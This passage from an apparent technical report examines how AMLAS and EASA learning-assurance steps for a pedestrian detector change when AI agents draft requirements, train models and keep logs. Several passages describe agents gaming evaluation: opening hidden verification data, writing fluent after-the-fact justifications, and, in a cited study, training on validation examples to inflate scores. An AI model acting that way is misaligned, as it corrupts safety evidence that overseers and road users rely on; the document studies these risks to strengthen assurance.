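Human developers know things about the world that are not in their data. An engineer who has driven past a school in the morning knows that children step out between parked cars, even if no training image shows it. Hawkins and colleagues list personal experience among the grounds for deciding how much risk is acceptable, along with scientific understanding, law, ethics and the failures of similar systems. They also describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly expect of a component and the explicit requirements that developers can test. People close part of that gap with knowledge they never wrote down. An agent built on a large language model also has general knowledge of roads, and might list more hazards than a tired engineer would, but it has no knowledge of the particular car, camera or local crossings unless somebody has described them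 to it.

A developer can also give reasons for a choice and defend them. A reviewer can ask an engineer why she chose a large network over a small one, compare her answer with what her colleagues remember, and send the design back. Engineers sometimes invent their reasons afterwards, so a log is never perfect evidence. But an agent can write a fluent justification for any choice, including one it never compared with an alternative, and a search program selects a design only because it scored higher. Questioning is also of little use unless it can change the design, which it did not do for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Developers can also be held to account for their choices. Hawkins and colleagues point out that society often lets an accountable person, such as a driver or a doctor, interpret a vague standard like "tolerable risk". When a learned component takes over the driving,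 its designers have to interpret the standard in advance. If an agent writes the requirement, that judgement moves again, from the designers to something that nobody can hold to account.

Developers are also separate from the people who check their work. According to Hawkins and colleagues, verification data is hidden from developers because they could otherwise find a model that avoids one known failure without fixing the wider class of failures. Human testers may have a different manager, a different office and no stake in the model's success, which provides some of this separation. An AI agent with access to the whole project disk may open the verification folder while searching for more night images.

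People also work slowly, which keeps their records short enough to review. An engineer who trains one detector a day and logs each one has 60 entries after 60 working days, which a reviewer can read in an afternoon. An agent that runs 40 experiments a night produces 2,400 entries over the same period, which would take 200 hours to read at five minutes each. Slow work also makes the important entries easier to identify. AMLAS requires developers to justify all "key decisions", and for an engineer these are usually the ones that took some thought. In an agent's log, a small change to the learning rate can look just like a new rule that drops every image with a blurred pedestrian.

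### AMLAS step by step

The table uses AMLAS's activity numbers. Where a step has a mechanical part and a part that needs judgement, the table gives an answer for each.

| AMLAS activity | Human presumed by | Lost if an agent does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allocate safety requirements to the detector | Wording: domain experts or regulations supply the system requirements | Knowledge of how this car can hurt people, and someone who answers for the accepted risk |
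| 3. Write measurable requirements | Wording, in a note: domain experts and developers interpret risk thresholds together | The judgement that 0.93 or 5 pixels is safe enough |
| 4. Validate the requirements | Wording, for one of two common methods: domain experts review them | A check against what the requirements were for |
| 6. Specify the data | Job | Knowledge of conditions that matter but that existing data lack |
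| 7. Collect development and internal test data | Job | Reasons for reusing or altering data that a reviewer can question |
| 7. Collect verification data | Wording: a team with a "different mindset" | Someone who wants to break the model and didn't build it |
| 8. Validate the data | Counting: none. Accepting gaps: job | Judgement about which gaps are harmless |
| 10. Choose the type of model | Wording, optional: "expert knowledge" | Reasons that don't come from the scores |
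| 10. Train candidates | None | Nothing |
| 10. Keep the development log | Job | Reasons open to challenge, in a record short enough to read |
| 11. Test candidates and select one | Testing: none. Weighing errors: job | Someone who answers for trading missed pedestrians against needless braking |
| 13. Test on hidden data | Wording: a "development team", and in a note separate engineers | Separation, if the same agent or model built the detector |
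| 13. Prove properties | Proof: none. Stating the property: job | Confidence that the property matters on the road |
| 15. Integrate, predict errors, monitor | Monitoring: none. Predicting errors: job | Experience of what goes wrong in traffic |
| 16. Test in the vehicle | Running tests: none. Evaluation: wording ("stakeholders") | The opinion of people who will use the system |
| 2, 5, 9, 12, 14, 17. Complete the argument patterns | Job | Someone prepared to defend the link between evidence and claim |

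Collecting verification data is the step that most plainly presumes human qualities, since the team has to look for realistic ways to break the model. An agent could generate thousands of difficult combinations of weather, light and traffic in an hour, probably more than a team could, but it is less clear whether the agent would know which are realistic. An agent whose instructions reward a finished detector also has no reason to look hard for cases where the detector fails.

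Selecting a model also leaves a small but important task for people. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, five candidates all meet the minimum accuracy for every class of object, and each performs best on a different class. Somebody has to decide which class matters most, and the answer may differ between country roads and city streets. An agent can report the five results accurately, but the choice depends on where the manufacturer plans to sell the car.

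### Learning assurance step by step

EASA's objectives need a separate table because they divide the work more finely than AMLAS does.

| EASA objectives | Human presumed by | Lost if an agent does it |
|---|---|---|
| DA-01: plan the process | Job | A commitment from the people who will do the work |
| DA-02 to DA-06: capture requirements and the design domain | Job | Knowledge of conditions beyond the data |
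| DA-07: validate them | Wording, in the means of compliance: subject-matter experts | Review by people who know the whole system |
| DA-08, DA-09: report derived requirements | Job | Someone who notices that a training choice created a requirement |
| DM-01, DM-03, DM-04: collect and prepare data | Job | Reasons for what the developer dropped or corrected |
| DM-02: label data | Wording, in both directions | Someone whose judgement fixes the right answer |
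| DM-05: engineer features | Wording, in a footnote | Understanding of the physics behind the inputs |
| DM-06: split the data | Job | Separation, if the agent that splits the data also trains on them |
| DM-07: verify the data | Wording, in the means of compliance: expert judgement | Judgement about what the data leave out |
| LM-01, LM-05, LM-06, LM-15: describe the model and its results | None | Nothing |
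| LM-02: set learning requirements | Job | Reasons that somebody settled before seeing the results |
| LM-03: qualify the training environment | Job | An engineer who would notice a faulty tool |
| LM-04, LM-14: bound generalisation | None | Nothing, while the test data stay hidden |
| LM-07, LM-08, LM-11: bias, variance, repeatability | Measuring: none. Choosing the model family: job | Reasons for the choice |
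| LM-09, LM-10, LM-12, LM-13: test the trained model | Running tests: none. Devising hard cases: job | Separation |
| DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12: confirm that verification is complete | Job | A second opinion |
| IMP-01 to IMP-03: set requirements for the conversion | Job | Knowledge of the target system |
| IMP-04, IMP-06 to IMP-11: convert and verify the inference model | None, for most of the work | Little |
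| IMP-05: build the inference software | Job, through ordinary software assurance | Independent review |
| CM-01: control versions | Storing versions: none. Explaining changes: job | A history that a person can follow |
| QA-01: assure the process | Job | Separation from whoever did the work |
| EXP-01, EXP-02: identify who needs explanations | Wording, in the objective | An engineer who understands the model well enough to explain it |

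The entry for labelling reflects two EASA statements that seem to conflict. In a footnote to its passage on automated data pipelines, EASA writes that not every step can be completely automated, and gives feature engineering and data labelling as examples. A few pages later, it writes that annotation can be "a manual or automated process". EASA also expects the applicant to create, refine and review the labelling rules, so the two statements can both be true if a program may apply the labels under those rules. EASA doesn't spell out this reading. It also singles out manual annotation as a source of errors, so it doesn't treat people as the more reliable labellers.

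Feature engineering hardly matters for the detector, because many vision systems, as EASA notes, use convolutional networks, which learn their own features from images. Labelling matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 test images each contain a pedestrian, and a labelling program wrongly marks 40 of them as empty, mostly images of people in dark coats at dusk. If the detector misses the same 40 people and 30 others, it agrees with the labels on 970 images and appears to be 97% accurate, but it has found only 930 of the pedestrians, or 93%. A person checking a sample of the dusk images could notice the labelling errors, while a second program with the same weakness would not.

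Derived requirements are easier to overlook, because this step can depend on a person even when no document mentions one. Suppose the agent halves the resolution of every image to speed up training. With the camera's focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres is 34 pixels high before the change and 17 after it. This may create a new limit on the detector's range. An engineer who made the change would probably mention it to the safety team, and DA-08 relies on that. The agent might record the change accurately, but only as a line of code that nobody recognises as a requirement.

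Verifying the data (DM-07) combines the two kinds of work. One method that EASA cites plots the data so that a reviewer can look for clusters and empty spaces, and it uses two or three dimensions because people struggle to read more. A program can find the empty spaces without the plot, but an expert still has to decide whether a space corresponds to something that happens on the road.

### Whether the texts require people at all

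A manufacturer could object to the whole audit because both frameworks set outcomes, leave the method open and never explicitly require a person. Much in the texts supports this. AMLAS's "shall" sentences mention a data collection team and a development team in passing, but none requires a manufacturer to staff those teams with people. EASA mentions subject-matter experts in a means of compliance, which an applicant may replace with another. It also describes automated pipelines as a way to build and test models quickly and reliably.

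EASA's treatment of bought-in models helps the manufacturer even more. If an applicant uses a ready-made commercial model, EASA drops objective LM-02, which covers the reasons for choosing the model family and learning algorithm. For LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11, the applicant can rely on the supplier's documentation and may never speak to anyone who trained the model. The manufacturer can reasonably ask why the choices behind an agent's model should have to be explained better than those behind a purchased one.

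The concession has limits. If the supplier's documentation is insufficient, the objectives it was meant to cover apply again. The applicant must also prepare its own test data and check that the model's functions suit the job. A model developed by an agent has no outside supplier whose records could fill the gap, and the reliability of the agent's own log is in question.

AINonline reports that EASA wants humans to stay involved in AI developments, but this doesn't settle the matter against the manufacturer either. The wording is the outlet's paraphrase. The human in EASA's AI levels is the end user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller, so the levels don't specify who should train a model. In the Level 3 applications that EASA added in Proposed Issue 03, that user may be absent during the operation.

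Among the assurance objectives, EXP-01 comes closest to requiring a human developer. EASA has the applicant list everyone besides end users who needs to understand the system, including engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, with their roles, expected expertise, and any assumptions about their training. The objective requires people who can follow an explanation of the model, but they need not have built it.

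So the manufacturer is nearly right about the literal wording of the texts. Whether an agent's work would also achieve the outcomes is a separate question, and three rows of the tables give different results.

#### Validating the requirements

Hawkins and colleagues require the team to show that the measurable requirements capture the intent of the original safety requirements. Simulation is one accepted method, so the manufacturer could have an agent run the simulation and count the collisions. This would show whether the requirements are good enough in the simulated scenes, but not whether those are the right scenes. If the scenes leave out people who have fallen on the crossing, the requirements pass without being tested on that case.

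An agent could propose such scenes, and might think of some that the experts had missed. But "intent" refers to what somebody wanted the requirement to achieve, and a simulation can test for that only through the scenes people approve. The manufacturer's argument therefore fails for this row. People don't have to write the scenes or run the simulation, but someone who knows the hazards has to review the scenes.

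#### Justifying the choice of model

Hawkins and colleagues write that developers may base the type of model on "expert knowledge and previous experience", and require only that they record the rationale. An agent's rationale meets that requirement, but how well it supports the choice depends on the entry. In one of their sample entries, the developers set a classification threshold to keep false positives in the development data below a limit. An agent could write that entry truthfully, because the limit is the only reason for the threshold and anyone can check whether the threshold meets it.

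The choice of model type is different because it can depend on more than accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of decision trees, which may suit some medical problems better than neural networks because clinicians can follow how they reach a result. If the agent records only that its chosen type scored highest, the internal test results support all four claims of stage 4. The evidence for three of those claims then only restates the evidence for the fourth, so the safety case looks broader than it is.

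EASA allows an applicant to reconstruct missing records by reverse engineering when a component moves to a higher assurance level, and the manufacturer might cite this to defend giving reasons late. Elsewhere, EASA warns about justification after the fact and confirmation bias, and advises applicants to set their criteria for choosing statistical checks in advance. For the detector's log, the manufacturer's argument holds for thresholds with a stated target, but not for the choice of model type unless somebody wrote the criteria down first.

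#### Separating verification from development

The manufacturer's premise is wrong here because nobody can see independence in the results, which is why AMLAS requires a verification log. But independence doesn't require people in the way that validating intent does. The binding text requires verification activities to be independent of development activities, and only a note mentions separate engineers, teams and organisations. Two agents with separate instructions and access could comply with that text. An administrator can probably block an agent's access to a folder more reliably than a manager can stop colleagues from talking.

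AMLAS calls for more separation between development and verification as the model becomes more critical, and EASA has a grade for objectives that an applicant should satisfy "with independence". Neither scale has an obvious place for two copies of one AI model, which can have separate access rights and still overlook the same mistake. The requirement in this row can therefore be met without a human verifier at low criticality, where locked access may be enough, but this becomes doubtful as criticality rises.

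### Steps that carry over unchanged

A practical test of whether a step carries over to AI developers is whether an outsider could repeat it from the recorded inputs and get the same answer, without knowing who did it first. For AMLAS, this covers training a candidate with fixed settings, scoring it on internal test data, scoring the chosen model on hidden data, checking a proof of a property that somebody has already stated, and running the vehicle through agreed scenarios. Two training runs can differ by chance, but that is also true when engineers do the training. Monitoring light levels while the car is driving also carries over, because the monitor works the same way whoever trained the detector.

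For learning assurance, the unchanged steps include describing the architecture, recording training curves, repeating training runs to test stability, measuring the effect of lower precision, calculating and checking generalisation bounds, and comparing the inference model with the trained one. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fits this division reasonably well, because the agents' numbers held up but their experimental choices did not.

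These steps remain sound only if their inputs are sound. A score of 0.94 on 15,000 representative hidden images supports a claim of 0.93 whether an engineer or an agent ran the test. If the agent also chose the images, labelled them and set the requirement, the calculation is still correct but no longer provides much evidence about safety at the crossing.

Many of the remaining steps can be split between an agent and a person. In data validation, a script can check the detector's 60 cells and find that one, heavy rain at night in the farthest distance band, contains no pedestrians. An engineer who knows how the car drives in rain can then decide whether the detector needs such images, or whether the car will always be going slowly enough in those conditions not to need them.

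## Setting and validating requirements when agents draft them

An agent can draft every requirement for the pedestrian detector, from the list of hazards to the data specification, in minutes and in a layout that fits AMLAS or EASA guidance. Engineers normally draw on their knowledge of the car and the road to do this work, so an assessor has to check whether the agent's draft still describes what the car must do, and whether the people who approved it would have noticed if it didn't.

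### From the hazard to the data

The hazard is that the car hits someone on the crossing. The detector can contribute by missing a pedestrian, by placing her on the pavement when she is in the road, or by finding her too late. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 metres to stop. A detector that starts looking at 50 metres therefore has 27 metres, or just under two seconds, to find the pedestrian. At ten frames a second, that is 19 frames.

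The requirements on the model only make sense in this context. An accuracy of 0.93 on single frames may be enough if the car has 19 attempts, but would be far too low if it had one. With the detector's camera, the 5-pixel tolerance equals 25 centimetres at 50 metres and 50 centimetres at 100 metres, so it would satisfy Hawkins and colleagues' sample limit of 50 centimetres only up to 100 metres. For robustness, they suggest considering variation in the people, the surroundings and the sensor.

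Each requirement on the model then leads to a requirement on the data:

| Requirement on the model | Requirement on the data | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Find pedestrians from 50 metres | Images from the height and angle of this car's camera, at 50 metres and closer | Relevance |
| Work in all defined lighting, whatever the pose | People walking, standing, sitting and lying, each in sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting | Completeness |
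| Place people within 5 pixels | Labels that mark the edge of the person nearest the road, with errors well under 5 pixels | Accuracy |
| Reach an accuracy of 0.93 | Enough empty and occupied crossings, and enough children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothes | Balance |

AMLAS also calls for a written justification that data meeting these requirements would make an adequate model possible. Agents write such documents fluently, so the existence of one is weak evidence that anyone considered whether the claim is true.

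### The semantic gap

Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people expect of a component and what its requirements state, which they attribute to the transfer of perception and decisions from an accountable person to a machine. A driver doesn't need a definition of "pedestrian" to brake for a child on a scooter, a man in a wheelchair or somebody kneeling to pick up shopping. A detector has none of this knowledge unless someone writes it down or puts it in the data, and Hawkins and colleagues consider it very hard to formalise a complete set of requirements for such open environments.

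One of their own sample requirements shows how wide the gap can be. It requires every box that the detector draws around a pedestrian to be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Taken literally and on its own, a box around one shoe would satisfy this requirement, as would a detector that never draws a box. The separate requirement to find people partly fixes this. An engineer would also understand what the writer meant, but a search program that optimises against the literal wording would not.

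The 0.93 requirement is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify which 7% of people the detector may miss. Suppose 1,000 test images each show one person, and 50 of these people use wheelchairs or mobility scooters. A detector that misses all 50 and 20 others still finds 93%.

Later tests rarely catch this kind of error because they are based on the requirement. If the requirement covers only people who are walking or standing, the data team's images and the internal test data contain only those poses, and the verifiers check the model against the same requirement, so the model passes every test. A verification team looking for realistic failures might still test the model on wheelchair users, and road tests might include some, but neither is required.

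Hawkins and colleagues note that machine-learning developers often treat the data as the specification and find the lack of detailed requirements appealing. This works poorly for rare events such as accidents, because the data contain few examples or none.

An agent asked who might be on a crossing will probably list mobility scooters, horse riders and roadworkers faster than a meeting of engineers would, which narrows the gap. But it can also write precise sentences about things nobody has decided. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) describes this failure in language models asked to draft a document that was meant only to set the bounds of a problem. The models could not separate needs from requirements and went straight to requirements, which were often over-specified. For the detector, a model might fix the camera's resolution before anyone had decided whether a camera alone was enough.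 Reviewers may then argue about the resolution and never consider whether the detector needs other sensors.

### Checking that the data are complete

Checking completeness can take a lot of work. The road-sign classifier in AMLAS, for example, has 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and occlusion. A collection of 100,000 images would average about six per combination, but real collections cluster around clear weather and unobstructed signs, which would leave many combinations with no images.

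Counting the images for each combination of conditions is easy once every image is tagged with its weather, time and occlusion. At ten seconds an image, tagging 100,000 images would take a person 278 hours, but an agent with a vision model could do it overnight. The agent could then search archives for the missing combinations and draft an explanation for every gap that remained. A sample of the tags needs checking, because if the vision model mistakes light fog for cloud, the tags will show full coverage of cloudy conditions that the data lack.

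The agent's explanations are harder to trust. If it writes a paragraph about each of 3,000 empty combinations, reading them at one minute each takes 50 hours. Engineers would do better to group the gaps by consequence and write the reasons for the serious groups themselves. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 matters more than reading it as 30, so gaps in the images of 40 mph signs deserve attention before gaps in the images of parking signs.

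As with the detector's 60 cells, counting misses any factor that the categories leave out. The classifier's seven kinds of weather allow fog or rain but not both, and they omit glare from a low sun. The occlusion levels record how much of a sign is hidden but not which part, although a leaf over the "4" does far more harm than a leaf of the same size over the border. Hawkins and colleagues want teams to justify the levels they choose when they divide a continuous quantity into steps. EASA adds that in computer vision some parameters of the operational design domain need a semantic definition, which describes them by their meaning because no instrument measures them directly.

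An agent can easily suggest more categories, but adding five levels of glare would raise the total to 84,280 combinations and cut the average to about one image each. The team then has to choose between covering more conditions and having more images of each, and the choice depends on which conditions cause crashes. Some gaps will remain either way, because nobody can film certain scenes, such as a small child running in front of a fast car (an example from Hawkins and colleagues). If an agent fills such a gap with synthetic images, the team has to identify how they differ from real ones and show that the differences don't affect safety.

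### How well language models draft hazard analyses

The largest test so far comes from the car industry. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. They then look up the three ratings in a fixed table to get an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). ASIL A is the least demanding and D the most, the reverse of the order used in aviation. Events below A get the label QM, for quality management, and need no special safety measures.

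Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, assembled 3,000 such cases from industrial projects and tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them, with three worked examples per case. The models were good at naming the people at risk, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 when they answered directly, but poor at assigning the ASIL. The best ASIL score was 0.261 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. A few simple hand-written rules scored 0.171, beating five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

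Asking the models to reason step by step made some of the errors more dangerous. Among events that experts had rated A, B or C, the share that models rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. A project that accepted those ratings would have dropped the special safety measures for about two in five of these events. Models also overestimated risk. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h towards a junction, with a vulnerable road user crossing 33 metres ahead. Experts judged the situation easy to control and assigned ASIL B, while the model rated it nearly uncontrollable and assigned ASIL D, which would be safe but expensive.

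Wu and colleagues conclude that models write plausible hazard descriptions but classify risk badly. However, in their own tests, no model scored above 0.200 on whether its descriptions preserved the experts' chain of causes and the details of the scene. Another language model gave these scores, though its ratings agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180. The expert answers are also open to dispute, and the benchmark covers only one malfunction, unintended drive torque, so it gives no direct evidence about missed pedestrians.

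Results from other hazard-analysis methods are similar. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a plant asking what would happen if, for example, there were more flow than intended, or none. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19% to 37% of model-generated scenarios made sense, and that the proposed safeguards leaned heavily towards procedures. The equivalent for the detector would be telling drivers to take care at crossings instead of fitting a radar.

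In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses alone and found weaknesses in the work of both. One of the analyses used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy for the same method, but their software has the narrower job of helping engineers build and complete an analysis. Similarly, *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) found that models were generally reliable at sorting requests and tracing links between documents, but more prone to unsupported or incomplete output when writing new requirements.

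### A person writes and an agent criticises

In this arrangement, engineers write the hazards and requirements, and the agent checks them for gaps, contradictions and vague wording. The engineers think about the crossing before the agent's output can influence their view of it, and the agent does the kind of work that models have done better.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, tries to put numbers on the benefit. Let *q*ₕ be the share of hazards that an analyst finds alone and *q*ₐ the share that the AI finds alone. If the analyst goes first and the AI then searches for more, the expected share found is

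*Q* = *q*ₕ + (1 − *q*ₕ) · *η* · (1 − *ρ*) · *q*ₐ

Here *η* is the share of the AI's new suggestions that the analyst accepts, and *ρ* is how far the analyst's list narrows the AI's search. With *q*ₕ = 0.85, *q*ₐ = 0.65, *η* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.3, the pair finds about 90% of the hazards, five percentage points more than the analyst alone. Siddique chose these values for illustration and did not measure them, so the formula is useful mainly for comparing arrangements.

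Siddique discusses elsewhere in the paper how managers who see an AI finish in minutes tend to shorten the schedule, but the calculation leaves this out. If they cut the analyst's time by 40% and her *q*ₕ falls in proportion, from 0.85 to 0.51, the formula gives 67%, which is worse than she would have done with no AI and the full time.

Reviewers can also rely on an agent's criticism instead of reading carefully. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, asked 34 computer engineering students to find faults such as ambiguity and contradiction in two sets of about 40 requirements, once with ChatGPT and once without. Detection scores were about 8% lower with ChatGPT, and the students saved no time. Students who started with ChatGPT also improved less by the second session, by about 7% compared with 12% for those who started without it. The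 uncertainty ranges overlap, and professionals may well react differently because the students were novices and the requirements described simple video games. Broccia and colleagues suggest using the model only after a first inspection.

Agents' judgement of requirements is also uneven. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) compared models' ratings of requirements with experts' ratings and found that newer generations did not consistently do better than older ones. A team therefore has to test how well each new version judges requirements before relying on it.

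### An agent drafts and experts review

There is a case for this arrangement. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that support from language models makes hazard analysis manageable for teams that would otherwise find it too much work. For the detector, reviewing a draft of 200 requirements could take two days, whereas writing them took three weeks.

The arrangement depends on reviewers finding what the draft lacks. Siddique describes four reasons why they may not. The draft defines what counts as a hazard. Checking the listed items uses up the time for finding unlisted ones. Reviewers doubt a hazard that the AI didn't mention, and managers shorten the review. In the formula for a single reviewer,

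*Q* = *q*ₐ + (1 − *q*ₐ) · *α* · *γ* · *q*ₕ

*α* combines the first three effects and *γ* is the share of the usual time that remains. Siddique's illustrative values are *α* = 0.168 and *γ* = 0.6, which give 68%, far below the 85% that the analyst would find alone. By the same formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards itself before the arrangement matched an unaided analyst. (The paper prints 74%, but putting that figure into the formula gives a total of only 76%.)

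With the full schedule, the result is 70% for reviewing a draft and 90% for writing first. When managers cut 40% of the time in both cases, the results are 68% and 67%. So the order of work matters in this model only if the organisation protects the time for it.

The experimental evidence is less clear, but it supports the concern about ready approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Both conditions apply to requirements review. Reviewers can approve a requirement with a click, but to reject it they have to write a better one and perhaps reopen the hazard analysis.

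Reviewers can't rely on clumsy wording to warn them either. *ReqBrain* (2025) reports that when evaluators judged whether a person or a specially trained model had written a requirement, their precision was 50.7% (95% confidence interval 44% to 56%), no better than chance. They also gave both kinds of requirement the same median mark for syntax. This is good for readability, but polished wording no longer indicates that an engineer took care over the content.

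Adding reviewers helps to a limited extent. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) concludes that neither a language model nor a single person reliably spots poorly written requirements, and recommends using several people. The paper's evaluators had an advantage that ordinary reviewers lack, because the flawed requirements were altered copies of ones they had already accepted and may have remembered.

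A team can measure how well its reviewers find faults by planting some. Suppose someone plants 20 in the detector's draft requirements, some by changing a number and others by deleting a requirement. If the reviewers find 14 of these and 21 real faults, they are catching about 70%, which suggests there are about 30 real faults in all and nine still in the draft. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones. The deletions matter most because nothing in the draft prompts a reviewer to look for them. Under EASA's learning assurance, this check would fit naturally into the expert review that supports DA-07.

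### An agent drafts and simulation validates

Reviewers can get bored or defer to the draft, and simulation avoids both problems. Simulating a car whose detector only just meets the requirements shows whether the numbers are strict enough, which reviewers find hard to judge by reading. The team can also lower the detector's accuracy in steps, from 0.93 to 0.90 and 0.85, to find the level at which the simulated car starts hitting people.

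To simulate the detector, somebody has to decide how it fails, and the requirement doesn't specify this. If the detector misses each pedestrian at random on 7% of frames, it is extremely unlikely to miss anyone in all 19 available frames, and the simulated car passes. A detector that never sees 7% of pedestrians, such as those in wheelchairs, also satisfies the 0.93 requirement, but the car drives at those people. An agent that drafts the requirement and then sets up the simulation can apply the same interpretation to both, and random misses are simpler to program.

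The simulator needs its own evidence too. Hawkins and colleagues note that simulators used to generate data may need separate approval, similar to the qualification of tools in aviation, and the same reason applies to simulators used to validate requirements. If the simulated road is always dry, a braking assumption that fails in the wet will pass, no matter how many dry runs are added.

Simulation is therefore most useful for thresholds and tolerances, provided that engineers have already written down the scenes and the pattern of failures. It can't replace the list of who uses the crossing. For the detector, it is sensible for engineers to write that list and define a pedestrian before any agent produces a draft. The agent can then add candidates to the list, expand it into data requirements and run the simulations, while the experts focus their review on risk ratings and missing cases.

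An assessor can't tell from the finished document whether the team followed this order. Siddique observes that two hazard tables can look identical when one came from thorough analysis and the other from a draft that people only edited. The assessor should ask who produced the first version of each part, which hazards came from people and which from the agent, and how well the agent did on comparable analyses where experts already knew the answers.

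## Justifying architectures and hyperparameters found by automated search

AMLAS's learning argument includes claims that the type of model (G4.5), its parameters (G4.6) and the development process (G4.7) were appropriate, and the development log is the only evidence for all three. If a program tried 1,000 networks for the detector and kept the one with the highest score, the only reason a truthful log can contain for each claim is that score.

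A high score is still some evidence, but its strength depends on how the search worked, how many candidates it scored and how many images it used.

### How a search works

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) treats architecture search as a special case of hyperparameter search and divides both into three parts. The search space is the set of candidates the program may consider. The search method picks the next candidate to try. The evaluation method estimates how good a candidate is, usually by training it and scoring it on internal test data.

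*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) includes a search space of at most 4,368 networks, with three to eight layers, 13 widths, two to eight attention heads, four activation functions and two kinds of attention. Random search, the simplest method, picks 100 of these at random and keeps the best. Evolutionary methods keep a population of good networks, alter parts of them and replace worse networks with better variants. The study's agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, makes one change to the training script, trains for five minutes, and undoes the change unless the validation score improves. The agent isn't restricted to a fixed list of changes, so its search space is anything it can write into the script.

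The first architecture searches trained every candidate fully and took thousands of GPU-days. Later searches used shorter training runs, which can rank candidates in the wrong order, as can letting candidates share weights. Li and Talwalkar trained four language networks for 300 passes through the data and then continued to 3,600. The network tied for second after 300 passes finished last, and the one that had been last finished second.

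People traditionally write the search space, which takes expertise and must be redone for each kind of task. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a language model instead. The model designs a starting network and divides it into up to 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable modules. An ordinary search program then looks for the best combination. The researchers still chose the score, the data available to the system, limits of 11 GB of memory and 320 trained networks, and a rule for stopping early.

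For the detector, these remaining decisions affect safety on the road. If people tell the program to maximise overall accuracy, it will keep a network that misses every wheelchair user, as long as that network gains slightly more on everyone else. If they set no limit on processing time, the chosen network may be too slow for the 19 frames the car has. An agent can also make these decisions, but then no person has checked the score against the hazard.

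### Why the best score overstates the winner

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate detectors, each with a true accuracy of 0.915, meaning it would be right on 91.5% of an endless supply of images from the crossing. None meets the requirement of 0.93. The program scores them all on the same 2,000 internal test images.

On average, a candidate gets 1,830 images right, but the number varies by chance. The standard deviation of its score is

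*σ* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.915 × 0.085 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0062

or about 12.5 images. A score of 0.93 takes 1,860 correct answers, which is 30 more than average, or 2.4 standard deviations of luck. The chance of this is about 0.8% for one candidate. If the candidates make their mistakes independently, about eight of the 1,000 will reach 0.93 anyway.

The program keeps the luckiest. The largest of *K* independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, *z* standard deviations above the mean, where *z* depends only on *K* and is 3.24 for 1,000 draws. The expected best score is therefore

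*p* + *zσ* = 0.915 + 3.24 × 0.0062 ≈ 0.935

The log can then truthfully record a score of 0.935 against a requirement of 0.93, even though the same network would probably score about 0.915 on 2,000 new images.

| Candidates scored | Expected best score when all have a true accuracy of 0.915 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.915 |
| 10 | 0.925 |
| 60 | 0.929 |
| 100 | 0.931 |
| 1,000 | 0.935 |
| 10,000 | 0.939 |

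The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks faster with the number of images. With 20,000 images instead of 2,000, the best of the 1,000 candidates would score about 0.921 and would not appear to meet the requirement.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If their true accuracies vary around 0.915 with a standard deviation of 0.006, about the same as that of the chance error in their scores, the winner will score about 0.943 and have a true accuracy of about 0.928. That is better than the average candidate but still below the required 0.93. About six of the 1,000 candidates do meet the requirement, but choosing the highest score usually selects one that doesn't.

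#### Similar candidates

Networks trained on the same images tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the effect. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two candidates' errors, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. If every pair has the same *ρ*, the expected best score becomes

*p* + *zσ*√(1 − *ρ*)

At *ρ* = 0.5 the best of the 1,000 scores is about 0.929, and at *ρ* = 0.8 it is about 0.924. Each candidate gets about 170 of the 2,000 images wrong, and a correlation of 0.8 means any two share about 139 of those errors. Even at *ρ* = 0.8, the best score reaches 0.93 about one time in seven, because a test set that happens to be easy raises all the scores together.

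Similarity may partly explain why repeated testing has done less harm in machine learning than theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises several studies in which improvements on heavily used test sets mostly carried over to new data. In the paper's own experiments, Claude-based agents searched for models on eight tasks for up to several hundred rounds, and saw only a validation score after each round. Their scores on data they had never used stayed close to their validation scores throughout.

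The result depended on what the agents had access to. When Bertran and colleagues let the agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models scored more than 10% better on validation data than on unseen data. Often the agents had trained on the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues deliberately made this stress test easy to exploit, in some tasks by shrinking the validation set, so 38 in 102 isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary projects.

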